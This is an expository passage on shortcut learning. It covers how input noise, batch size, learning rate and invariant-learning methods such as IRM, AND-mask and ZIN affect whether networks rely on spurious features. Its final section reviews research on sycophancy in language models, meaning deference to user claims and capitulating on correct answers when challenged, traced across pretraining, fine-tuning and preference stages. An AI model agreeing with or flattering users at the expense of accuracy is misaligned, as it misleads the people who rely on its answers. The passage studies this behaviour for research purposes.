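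Whether ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes improve the second classifier depends on how often the shortcut matches the label and how separable each feature is, meaning how far apart its two classes lie relative to the spread within them. When the shortcut matches the label only moderately often, ℓ∞ changes improve the classifier across a wide range of separabilities. When the match is very strong, they help only if the intended feature is more separable than the shortcut. If the shortcut is more separable, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes can make the classifier worse.

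Mean strengths roughly explain this pattern. Suppose both features have a size of 1, and the shortcut matches the label 60% of the time. The intended feature then has a mean strength of 1, and the shortcut has 0.2. A shift of 0.1 reduces these to 0.9 and 0.1, so the intended feature loses a tenth of its strength and the shortcut loses half. If the shortcut matches 95% of the time, its mean strength is 0.9, and the same shift removes only about a ninth. Which feature benefits then depends on their relative sizes.

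In Wang and colleagues' main calculations, every feature has the same spread, so a more separable feature is also a larger one. Like Moayeri and colleagues, they therefore find that ℓ∞ training can strengthen a shortcut larger than the intended feature. They add that a weak correlation can protect against this.

Their perturbations were also tiny, limited to 0.01 for features with average sizes between 0.5 and 3, whereas the adversary in the linear example could erase the intended feature. Ordinary adversarial training, which computes new perturbations at every step, gave similar results to the two-stage version. But all the experiments used linear classifiers and artificial data with two features, because separability is hard to measure in real images.

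### Random noise in the input

Random noise does not consistently shift features toward the wrong label, so it leaves their mean strengths unchanged, but it can still hide a weak feature. Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to coloured digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time. The trained networks relied more on colour as a result, even though the noise carried no information about the label.

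Colour was the more prominent feature in these images. Differences between the average red and green images accounted for 25.4% of the variation in pixel values, compared with 16.6% for differences between the low and high digits. Li and colleagues prove a result about how noise affects features of different prominence. They start from a matrix of the similarities between all pairs of training examples, in which each feature appears as a direction with a strength β. They then add random noise of strength σ:

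- If β is at most σ, the noisy matrix retains almost no trace of the feature's direction when the dataset is large.
- If β is greater than σ, the squared alignment between the feature's original direction and the closest surviving one approaches 1 − σ²/β².

With σ = 1, a feature of strength 3 keeps an alignment of 0.89, while a feature of strength 1 disappears. The theorem applies to noise added directly to the similarity matrix, which is simpler than noise added to the pixels. It also describes which features are prominent in the data, so it explains which feature has an early advantage better than which one the network finally uses.

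### Batch size

Stochastic gradient descent computes each training step from a small batch of examples, so the step differs randomly from the one the full dataset would give. This optimisation noise is larger when batches are smaller. Li and colleagues found that smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, the opposite of the effect of noise in the images.

They explain the difference with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. In their model, each training example follows one of two strategies, directing training mainly towards either the intended feature or the shortcut. The payoff is how much that example's loss falls after a training step. Strategies with higher average payoffs spread, and examples occasionally switch strategies at random.

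The table gives the payoffs at the start, up to a constant factor. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much each strategy affects the other feature.

| Strategy of the example | Step trains the intended feature | Step trains the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Intended feature | 1 | −γ |
| Shortcut | γ | 1 |

The shortcut strategy is safer because its payoff is positive in both cases. If γ is 0.5 and the examples are split evenly between the two strategies, the average payoff is 0.25 for the intended feature and 0.75 for the shortcut. The intended feature has the higher payoff only if more than 75% of examples already follow it. Li and colleagues prove that with full-batch training, all examples follow the shortcut in the long run as random switches become rare.

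With small batches, a batch may by chance consist entirely of examples that follow the intended feature. They then avoid the penalty of −γ. If their payoff is higher than that of shortcut examples in a batch made up only of shortcut examples, their strategy can spread from a few lucky batches. Li and colleagues prove that all examples then end up following the intended feature, provided the dataset is large enough. The payoff condition is

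(1 + γ)w₂ > (1 − γ)w₁,

where w₁ and w₂ are the amounts of training that the intended feature and the shortcut have received so far. At γ = 0.5, the shortcut must have received more than a third as much training as the intended feature. It then has less loss left to remove, which lowers its payoff.

Both theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- The network already contains a separate subnetwork for each feature.
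- The two strategies push the weights in perpendicular directions with equal strength, and their angles to the actual training step stay constant.
- The combined training w₁ + w₂ stays at or below 1, and strictly below it in the full-batch case.

The full-batch theorem also bounds the difference between w₁ and w₂. Its statement bounds the intended feature's lead, but its proof bounds the shortcut's lead instead, and the algebra supports the proof. The unequal payoffs, which give the shortcut its advantage in full-batch training, are also an assumption.

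One experiment compared full-batch training with batches of 128 on slightly noisy coloured digits. The gradients from individual examples still grouped by colour after full-batch training, but grouped by digit after small-batch training. Test accuracy was 97.1% with full-batch training and 98.1% with small batches. Colour was as strongly correlated with the label in the test images as in the training images, so a network using colour alone would have scored about 90%. Both networks had therefore clearly learned a good deal about shape, and the small difference in their accuracy is weak evidence about how much each relied on colour.

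### Learning rate

A higher learning rate makes every training step larger, including its random part. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network at different learning rates. The intended feature always matched the label in their datasets, but the shortcut failed to match it in 2.5% or 10% of the training examples. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across learning rates on test data where the shortcut did not predict the label. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable.

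| Intended feature and shortcut | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape and colour | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Digit shape and colour | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Digit shape and colour | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| One digit and a brighter digit beside it | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Photograph and digit | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Longer and shorter parity | Fully connected | 55.3% | 85.7% |

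The learning rate mattered much less for the fully connected network than for the ResNets on coloured digits. For a larger model trained on CelebA, accuracy on the worst group ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%. Other settings could have similar effects. In one comparison on coloured digits, a ResNet-18's accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 90.3% depending on the batch size, and from 71.7% to 89.7% depending on the strength of a penalty on large weights.

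Barsbey and colleagues suggest that high learning rates work by producing confident mistakes. Once a network follows the shortcut, large steps quickly increase the size of its outputs, which makes it more confident on both majority and minority examples. They prove that as the outputs grow, the loss on minority examples grows exponentially relative to the loss on majority examples.

With 2.5% minority examples and margins of +2 for the majority and −2 for the minority, the minority accounts for 16% of the total weight in the gradient. At margins of +6 and −6, it accounts for 91%. Training with small steps might never reach margins that large, because the two groups' gradients on the shortcut cancel at a margin of ln 39, or about 3.7. Large steps can overshoot this point and produce a strong correction against the shortcut.

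In Chou and Hoang's smallest transformers, a large gradient from minority examples did not displace the shortcut, so displacing it must require something more. Barsbey and colleagues propose that the correction resets the parts of the network that compute the shortcut. On coloured digits, they classified each neuron by whether it responded more to shape or to colour. At a high learning rate, nearly all the neurons that favoured shape after about ten steps still did so at the end, while many that favoured colour did not. Training at a high rate may therefore make a network retain less of the shortcut, which remained highly decodable in Qiu and colleagues' networks.

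The evidence for this mechanism is mostly correlational. Across runs, the peak share of the training loss from minority examples strongly predicted test accuracy. The mechanism also needs minority examples whose labels the intended feature predicts correctly. Without any minority examples, a model that relies on the shortcut makes no confident mistakes. In the original coloured digits, where a quarter of the labels are wrong, a model that relied on shape would make confident mistakes too.

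### Why "robust to noise" is not one property

The table shows how different disturbances affect the two features from the linear example. Each figure is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only one of the features.

| Disturbance | Intended feature (±1) | Shortcut (±5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 1 | 84% | 80% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 2 | 69% | 80% |
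| Worst-case shift of 0.5 | 100% | 80% |
| Worst-case shift of 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Shortcut matches only 20% of labels | 100% | 20% |

A filter that keeps the more accurate feature would choose the intended feature under mild noise and the shortcut under stronger noise. A filter that keeps the feature whose accuracy changes least would favor the intended feature only after the correlation itself changed. Making the intended feature larger than the shortcut would reverse many of these results, because accuracy under noise and worst-case shifts depends on a feature's size relative to the disturbance.

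Optimisation noise has no row in the table because it leaves the inputs unchanged. It affects which feature the network learns, and in these experiments it favoured the intended feature. Smaller batches or a higher learning rate, which increase this noise, may therefore weaken a colour shortcut if the training data contain enough counterexamples. Adding noise to the images to remove the shortcut may instead strengthen it.

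## Whether shortcuts change from one data source to another

The assumption that shortcuts are unstable is strongest when "stable" means constant across environments, because a shortcut fails when its correlation with the label changes. Invariant learning therefore compares several environments and keeps the features that predict the label the same way in all of them.

### Why causes should be stable

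Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the causal argument with three random variables. X₁ has variance σ², the target Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. So X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The table shows the best weights for predicting Y in two environments with different values of σ².

| Inputs used | Weights at σ² = 10 | Weights at σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
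| X₂ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the predictor that uses the cause, X₁, alone has the same weight in both environments. The best weight on X₂ depends on how much Y varies, and at σ² = 0.1 it would be 0.17. Someone could set X₂ to a million in a new environment without affecting the link between X₁ and Y.

The argument covers any change that preserves the label's expected value given its direct causes. A predictor is invariant across all such changes only if it relies on those causes alone. If the intended feature is a cause of the label and the shortcut is not, a varied enough set of environments should separate them.

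### Causal structures that break the argument

The argument fails if the label causes the intended feature. Suppose a certain shadow appears on the scans of 75% of patients with a tumour and 25% of healthy patients. In a hospital where half the patients have tumours, a patient with the shadow has a 75% chance of having a tumour. In a hospital where a tenth do, the chance is 25%. The disease produces the shadow in the same way in both hospitals, but the shadow's relationship with the label changes, so an invariance test would reject the shadow.

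It also fails if the environments differ in how the label comes about, for example because two hospitals define a disease differently. It can also fail because of how the data were collected. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) give the example of a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the score even if it has no effect on quality. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can create spurious correlations and destroy the invariance of interest.

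### Invariant Risk Minimization

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) divides a network into a part Φ, which computes features, and a final classifier w. It looks for features for which a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment. Formally, it minimises the total loss

Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in every environment e,

where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. Solving this directly is difficult, because checking the condition means finding the best classifier for each environment at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty:

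Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (gradient of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

Φ now produces the answer directly, and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. If the gradient is not zero in some environment, scaling the network's outputs slightly up or down would lower the loss there, so the network is not optimal for that environment.

On the coloured digits, consider a network that outputs +c for one colour and −c for the other. With the logistic loss, the gradient in an environment where colour matches the label with probability p is

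c · (1/(1 + e^−c) − p).

It is zero when the network's confidence equals its accuracy. For colour, that requires a c of 1.39 where colour is right 80% of the time and 2.20 where it is right 90% of the time, so no single value works in both environments. Shape is right 75% of the time in every environment, so a c of 1.10 is optimal in all of them.

| Feature and its accuracy in training | c | Total loss | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
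|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, 75% and 75% | 1.10 | 1.125 | 0 |
| Colour, 80% and 90% | 1.73 | 0.845 | 0.015 |
| Colour, 85% and 85% | 1.73 | 0.845 | 0 |

In the original dataset (the first two rows), shape has a better total score than colour when λ is above about 20. In the experiment, IRM scored 70.8% on the training images and 66.9% on the test images, compared with 17.1% on the test images for ordinary training.

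### When colour is equally reliable everywhere

If colour matches the label 85% of the time in both training environments, its penalty is zero and its loss is lower than shape's, so it scores better at any λ. A network can lower the loss further by combining the two, with a weight of 1.73 on colour and 1.10 on shape. This predictor is also optimal in both environments, but its answer always follows colour because colour has the larger weight. On test images where colour matches the label 10% of the time, the predictor would be right 10% of the time.

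In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove for a linear model that if the spurious features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data can identify the invariant features. Likewise, if a language model earned approval by agreeing with the user on every topic, comparing topics would not separate the shortcut from the intended feature.

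*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes an experiment in which the shortcut, colour, may have been equally reliable in both environments. Each label had two possible colours, in a ratio of 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) did no better than ordinary training, although a network trained on greyscale images worked perfectly. If the two labels shared no colours, colour completely determined the label in both environments, and changing the ratio did not reveal that it was a shortcut.

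Keeping the constant feature is sometimes correct. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) reversed the roles of colour and shape in the coloured digits, so that colour determined the label with 85% reliability in every environment. Shape matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other and 10% in the test. IRM kept colour and scored 84.7% on the test images. Colour is the intended feature in this dataset, but nothing in the training data distinguishes it from a shortcut that happens to be constant.

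### Weaknesses of the gradient penalty

Even when the correlation varies, IRMv1 can fail to detect the change, because its penalty depends only on whether the outputs have the right overall scale. Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, studied this failure on variants of the coloured digits. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, work through a version in which shape and colour are each a single number, +1 or −1. Shape matches the label 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other.

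With a squared-error loss, four linear predictors have zero penalty in both environments, and a very large λ selects the one with the lowest training loss, which is roughly 0.63 × shape + 0.33 × colour. The table compares its average loss (half the squared error) with that of the best shape-only predictor.

| How often colour matches the label | IRMv1 | Ordinary training | Shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
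| 80% (training) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 75% (training) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 30% (test) | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 10% (test) | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

IRMv1 relied on colour more than ordinary training did. Setting the gradient to zero shows that the predictor IRMv1 learned would have no penalty at any strength of the colour correlation, so adding environments that differ only in colour would not reveal that the predictor relies on it.

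Methods that compare losses directly avoid this problem but are vulnerable to noise. VREx penalises the variance of the loss between environments, as does the feature-selection filter that Malarkkan and colleagues propose. VREx finds the shape-only predictor in the example without noise. When Jin and colleagues added different amounts of noise to the inputs in the two environments, both VREx and IRMv1 ignored the input at a very large λ. A network that uses only shape has a higher loss where the images are noisier, so it looks unstable, while a network that always outputs zero has the same loss everywhere. Comparing the covariance between output and label across environments, which independent noise does not affect, recovered the shape-only predictor almost exactly.

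### The AND-mask

Another way to use environments is to compare their gradients during training. *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two second-hand books of chess puzzles. One has the solutions drawn in as arrows, and the other has them written out by hand. A network could learn to read the arrows, the handwriting, or the chess positions, but only the last would help with a new book.

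Suppose the gradients from the two books push the weight for arrows up by 1 and 0, the weight for handwriting by 0 and 1, and the weight for chess by 0.2 and 0.2. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, so ordinary training learns both shortcuts faster than it learns chess. Averaging therefore acts like a logical OR, in that a feature gets a sizeable update if it helps in either book. The AND-mask requires agreement instead:

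1. Compute the gradient separately for each of the d environments.
2. For each weight, count +1 for every environment that pushes it up and −1 for every one that pushes it down.
3. If the size of this total is at least τd, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1, update the weight with the average gradient. Otherwise leave it unchanged.

With two books and τ = 1, only the weight for chess changes. With ten environments and τ = 0.8, at least nine must give the same sign, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the signs were random. Accordingly, the method prevented a network from memorising randomly labelled photographs, which have no shared pattern to learn.

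Agreement on direction is a weaker requirement than agreement on strength. In a linear model with one weight per feature, both training environments of the coloured digits increase the weight on colour until it reaches about 1.3. They then push it in opposite directions, so the mask stops increasing it. The weight on shape stops at about 0.9, so the model still follows colour. By this calculation, the AND-mask suits shortcuts that appear in a few environments, such as the arrows, but not one that points the same way in all of them.

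### Linear unit tests

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, tested these methods on small problems with five invariant features, five spurious ones and three environments of 10,000 examples each:

- Causes and effects extends the example of X₁ and X₂ to more dimensions.
- Cows and camels requires a model to classify animals that appear on their usual background 95%, 97% or 99% of the time. The background features are 100 times larger than the animal features.
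- Small margin has invariant features that separate the classes only narrowly, while the spurious ones separate them widely but in a different direction in each environment.

Each problem also has a scrambled version, in which a fixed rotation mixes all the features. In the test data, the researchers shuffled the spurious features between examples so that they carried no information. The oracle is a model also trained on shuffled data. The IGA method penalises differences between the environments' gradients. The table gives the test error averaged over the three environments, as squared error for the first problem and as the share of wrong answers for the others.

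| Problem | Ordinary training | IRMv1 | AND-mask | IGA | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 13.36 | 11.15 | 10.59 | 17.47 | 10.42 |
| Same, scrambled | 13.33 | 11.06 | 11.24 | 17.68 | 10.45 |
| Cows and camels | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Same, scrambled | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Small margin | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Same, scrambled | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

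IRMv1 and the AND-mask came close to the oracle on the first problem, but no method came close on the other two. The cows and camels problem resembles Hermann and colleagues' experiments on availability. The animal features are small, so a model needs very large weights to use them, and gradient descent is slow to produce such weights. The background correlations also vary by only a few percentage points.

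More environments helped on the small-margin problem. With about six, IRMv1 and the AND-mask approached the best possible result, because no single boundary based on the five spurious features could fit all the environments. Scrambling the features made the AND-mask fail again, because it compares individual weights and each weight now affected both kinds of feature. The figure of six agrees with Zhou and colleagues' theory. In their model, having one more environment than the number of spurious dimensions is generally enough to identify the invariant features.

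### Newer benchmarks

Results on real images are no more encouraging. DomainBed is a collection of image datasets used to test networks on a source missing from their training data. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that IRM, VREx and the AND-mask all performed poorly on DomainBed and that well-tuned ordinary training was a strong competitor, even though the validation data came from the same source as the test data, which should have made it easier to choose good settings. The paper's own method, which also works with gradients from different environments, beat ordinary training on these datasets.

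*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested methods that use a small unlabelled sample from the new source. On Waterbirds, CelebA and the coloured digits, most existing methods generalised poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training. Several of them try to give features the same distribution in every source, which can align backgrounds or colours instead of the intended features. The paper reports large gains for its own method on Waterbirds and CelebA, but only 6.6% on the coloured digits.

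Zhou and colleagues compared settings with low and high diversity. Diversity is how much the environments reveal about the spurious correlation. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group and needs group labels.

| Dataset and method | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ordinary training | 76% | 89% |
| CelebA, IRM | 82% | 90% |
| CelebA, Group DRO | 85% | 91% |
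| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 68% | 84% |
| Waterbirds, IRM | 74% | 86% |
| Waterbirds, Group DRO | 79% | 87% |

Better data helped ordinary training more than switching to IRM did. However, the high-diversity settings also had a weaker spurious correlation overall, so the improvement does not come only from more varied environments.

In their linear model, the number of examples needed grows as 1/γ², where γ measures how much the spurious features differ between environments. If the coloured digits followed the same rule, narrowing the gap from 80% versus 90% to 84% versus 86% would require 25 times as many images. Finding the invariant feature may also be computationally hard. Zhou and colleagues construct cases where the data suffice to identify it but, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume, no fast algorithm can find it. In their simulations, the best fast method needed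 up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

### Learning without labelled environments

Many datasets do not record which environment each example came from. Lin and colleagues prove that without that record, nobody can in general identify the invariant features from the inputs and labels alone. They give two coloured-digit datasets in which, once the two training environments are pooled, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time. Each combination of shape, colour and label is also as common in one dataset as in the other, but shape is the invariant feature in the first and colour in the second. EIIL, a method that infers environments from the mistakes of a first network, scored 67.2% on the first dataset and 17.8% on the second.

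Lin and colleagues therefore use additional information Z about each example, such as when or where it was recorded. Their method, ZIN, trains a small network to divide the examples into groups based on Z, choosing the division that gives the main network the highest penalty for varying across groups. The main network learns to predict the label while keeping that penalty low.

ZIN identifies the invariant features under two conditions and some technical assumptions. H is the remaining uncertainty about the label Y.

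- For the invariant features Xᵥ, no division into groups ρ(Z) gives any further information about the label: H(Y | Xᵥ, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | Xᵥ).
- For every spurious feature Xₛ, some division does: H(Y | Xₛ) − H(Y | Xₛ, ρ(Z)) is above zero by a fixed amount.

In the original coloured digits, colour leaves 0.610 bits of uncertainty about the label in the pooled data and an average of 0.595 bits when the two environments are separated. The difference is small but positive for colour and zero for shape. If colour were 85% reliable in both environments, its difference would also be zero, and the second condition would fail. Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN keeps the spurious feature in that case.

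The first condition rules out grouping examples by their labels, or by anything that directly causes or results from the label. Within a group where every label is the same, even the intended feature seems to relate to the label differently than it does elsewhere.

The choice of Z greatly affected ZIN's results. In one test, the networks had to tell whether celebrities were smiling, and gender was the shortcut. When Z was a single attribute, such as whether the person looked young, ZIN's accuracy on the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training. It rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% when given environments based on gender.

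### Changing the cue itself

Changing a cue directly can show whether a model relies on it, even when the cue's correlation with the label is constant. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a property Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two values z and z′, where X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had been z. For the coloured digits, we can test this by recolouring an image and checking whether the answer changes. A network that relies on colour fails the test even if colour is 85% reliable in every environment. Consistency training applies a similar idea to language models.

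Altering the property is harder in most text, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that an invariant predictor must meet on ordinary data from a single environment. Which condition applies depends on the direction of causation:

- If the label causes the input, the predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same label.
- If the input causes the label, and Z and the label share a hidden common cause, the predictions must be independent of Z overall.

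Using the wrong condition can penalise the intended feature. In the coloured digits, colour depends on the label, so the first condition is the right one. Among images with the same label, shape matches the label 75% of the time whatever the colour, so a network that uses only shape meets this condition. But shape and colour are both related to the label, so when colour is 85% reliable, they agree in 67.5% of images across the whole dataset. The second condition would therefore penalise the shape-only network.

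Veitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT on product reviews. In one experiment, they made common words such as "the" carry a spurious signal about the review's score. When they penalized violations of the correct condition, altering the signal changed 1.4% of predictions, compared with at least 2.8% when they penalized violations of the wrong one. In another experiment, the models predicted a product's category, with sentiment as the shortcut, and the wrong penalty made them more sensitive to changes in sentiment.

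These methods require someone to name the cue in advance, a step that environment-based filters were meant to avoid. They can also discard useful information. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more helpful reviews, so a helpfulness predictor that ignores every effect of sentiment would lose some accuracy.

### Using unstable features

Discarding an unstable feature can lower accuracy even when the filter identifies it correctly. On coloured digits whose colour matches 10% of the labels, the best invariant predictor is right 75% of the time, but predicting the opposite of what colour suggests would be right 90% of the time. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood and colleagues (2023) argue that a network should keep such features and relearn how to use them in each new environment.

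Their method does this without labels from the new environment. A simplified version for the coloured digits works as follows:

1. Use shape, the stable feature, to assign a provisional label to every new image. These labels are right 75% of the time.
2. Measure how often colour matches the provisional labels. If it matches 10% of the true labels, it will match 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 30% of the provisional ones.
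3. Correct for the errors in the provisional labels. The corrected figure is (0.30 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 10%, which is the true rate.
4. Combine the evidence from shape and colour, weighting each by its estimated reliability.

On coloured digits, the full method scored 88.1%, compared with about 70% for methods that used only shape and 89.9% for a network trained on labelled images from the new environment. The correction works even if the stable feature is only slightly better than guessing, although it then needs more data. It requires shape and colour to be independent among images with the same label. However, the method also did well on an artificial dataset that violated this condition, so a weaker condition may be enough. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) likewise treats when to use spurious correlations as something for a model to learn.

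Adapting to a new environment in this way still depends on correctly identifying a stable feature. If colour had matched 85% of the labels in every training environment, both colour and shape would have counted as stable, and the combined predictor would have followed colour. In the new environment, 90% of its provisional labels would have been wrong. Comparing environments can expose a shortcut only if its correlation with the label varies across the training environments.

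## Whether sycophancy survives later stages of training

Each new stage of training gives a model new data, in which an old shortcut may no longer predict the right answer. The model may keep the shortcut anyway, because gradient descent changes only the weights that affect its output on the new examples. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain et al., 2022) illustrates this with a linear classifier, whose output depends on a weighted sum of its inputs. If an input is zero in every new example, the gradient for its weight is also zero, so the weight keeps its value from the first stage. Weight decay would shrink the weight, but slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0001, 10,000 steps would reduce it by only 1%.

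Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained networks on the images, and then fine-tuned them on other datasets without the squares. Adding a square to a test image still caused errors, and more of them when only the last layer had been fine-tuned than when the whole network had. The researchers then added squares at random to the new training images, so that a square did not predict the label. Fine-tuning the whole network on these images removed the bias, but fine-tuning only the last layer did not fully remove it.

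Natural biases persisted too. One network first learned from photographs in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats. After fine-tuning on photographs without people, it remained highly sensitive to their presence, even when all its layers were retrained.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found less persistence. They compared a network that had first learned to recognise gender with three that had learned other attributes, such as wearing a hat. They fine-tuned all the layers of each network on 1,024 photographs for each of 11 new attributes, then measured the difference in false positive rates between women and men. For seven attributes, the network trained on gender ended up no more biased than the others. It was more likely to inherit bias when gender correlated strongly with the new attribute, when gender was easier to see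 than the attribute, and when there were few new examples. The extra bias disappeared after about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Wang and Russakovsky attribute the disagreement with the earlier study to its frozen layers. This cannot be the whole explanation, since some biases in the earlier study also survived full fine-tuning. The two studies also used different fine-tuning data. Photographs of both women and men can correct a network's use of gender, but photographs without people provide no training signal for changing how it responds to people.

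### Deference and capitulation

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Two forms of it turn out to have different histories:

- Deference is moving towards a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B" placed before a question.
- Capitulation is giving up an answer the model has already stated when the user objects, for example with "Are you sure?"

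A language model is usually trained in several stages. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which predicts the next word. Some developers add mid-training on a smaller, more selective mixture of data. Post-training then begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example prompts with answers to imitate, followed by preference optimisation on pairs of answers, one marked as better. RLHF does this through a reward model, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. Some recipes end with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check (RLVR).

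For a few open models, such as OLMo and Tülu, the developers have released a checkpoint from each of these stages, so researchers can test when sycophancy appears. Most of these models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

### A direction that lasts

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for sycophancy in the activations of OLMo-3 7B. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait. They extracted one from each of 17 pretraining checkpoints and tested it as follows:

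1. Describe a character who has the trait, or one who has the opposite trait, and let the model continue the text. A second model discards continuations that are incoherent or do not show the intended trait.
2. Average the activations at one layer over each set of continuations, and subtract one average from the other.
3. Add a multiple of this difference to the activations while a model writes new text, and have the second model judge whether the trait becomes stronger. This is called steering.

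A usable sycophancy vector existed within the first 0.22% of pretraining. It may have formed earlier, since the method works only once a model can write coherent text. Vectors from early checkpoints also made the fully post-trained model more sycophantic. The results were similar for a second model, Apertus 8B, whose earliest available checkpoint came 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). This is far above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size. But only 9% (0.3 squared) of the early vector's squared length lies along the final one, so most of the direction changed.

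A direction can persist through later training even if the model no longer acts sycophantically without steering, because steering supplies an activation that the model might not produce itself. Suppose a model agrees with the user whenever its activation along the direction exceeds 2. If training lowers the usual activation from 2.5 to 0.5, the model stops agreeing, but adding 2 through steering brings the activation back to 2.5 and makes the model agree again.

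In OLMo-3, steering towards sycophancy had less effect after DPO than before it, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe as suppression of the trait. But Blank, Ying and colleagues found that DPO more than doubled how often the same model capitulated (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026).

The answer also depends on which direction researchers extract. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on multiple-choice questions with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion and a false record of the model's own earlier answer. It extracts a direction from the post-trained model by comparing activations on questions where that model followed the cue with those on questions where it resisted. The same comparison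 in the base model, with the prompts still sorted by the post-trained model's behaviour, gave an almost unrelated direction. The average cosine between the two was 0.04 to 0.10 in four of five model families.

These results are compatible with a persona vector that forms early in training. A persona vector separates sycophantic text from its opposite, a distinction that a model can learn by reading about flatterers. The directions that Gupta and colleagues extracted separate the questions on which a particular model gives in from those on which it does not. A base model can represent the difference between sycophantic text and its opposite long before post-training determines which questions the model gives in on.

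### Scores after each stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured behaviour directly, with three benchmarks:

- SycEval tests capitulation. A user disputes correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with four increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the score is the rate at which the model switches to a wrong answer.
- The Perez benchmark tests agreement with opinions. Users describe themselves and their beliefs, then ask the model to choose between two positions, so a score of 50% is neutral.
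- ELEPHANT tests advice. The score averages how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

The table shows the scores in percent. Higher scores mean more sycophancy, and the preference stage is DPO or a close relative.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
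| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

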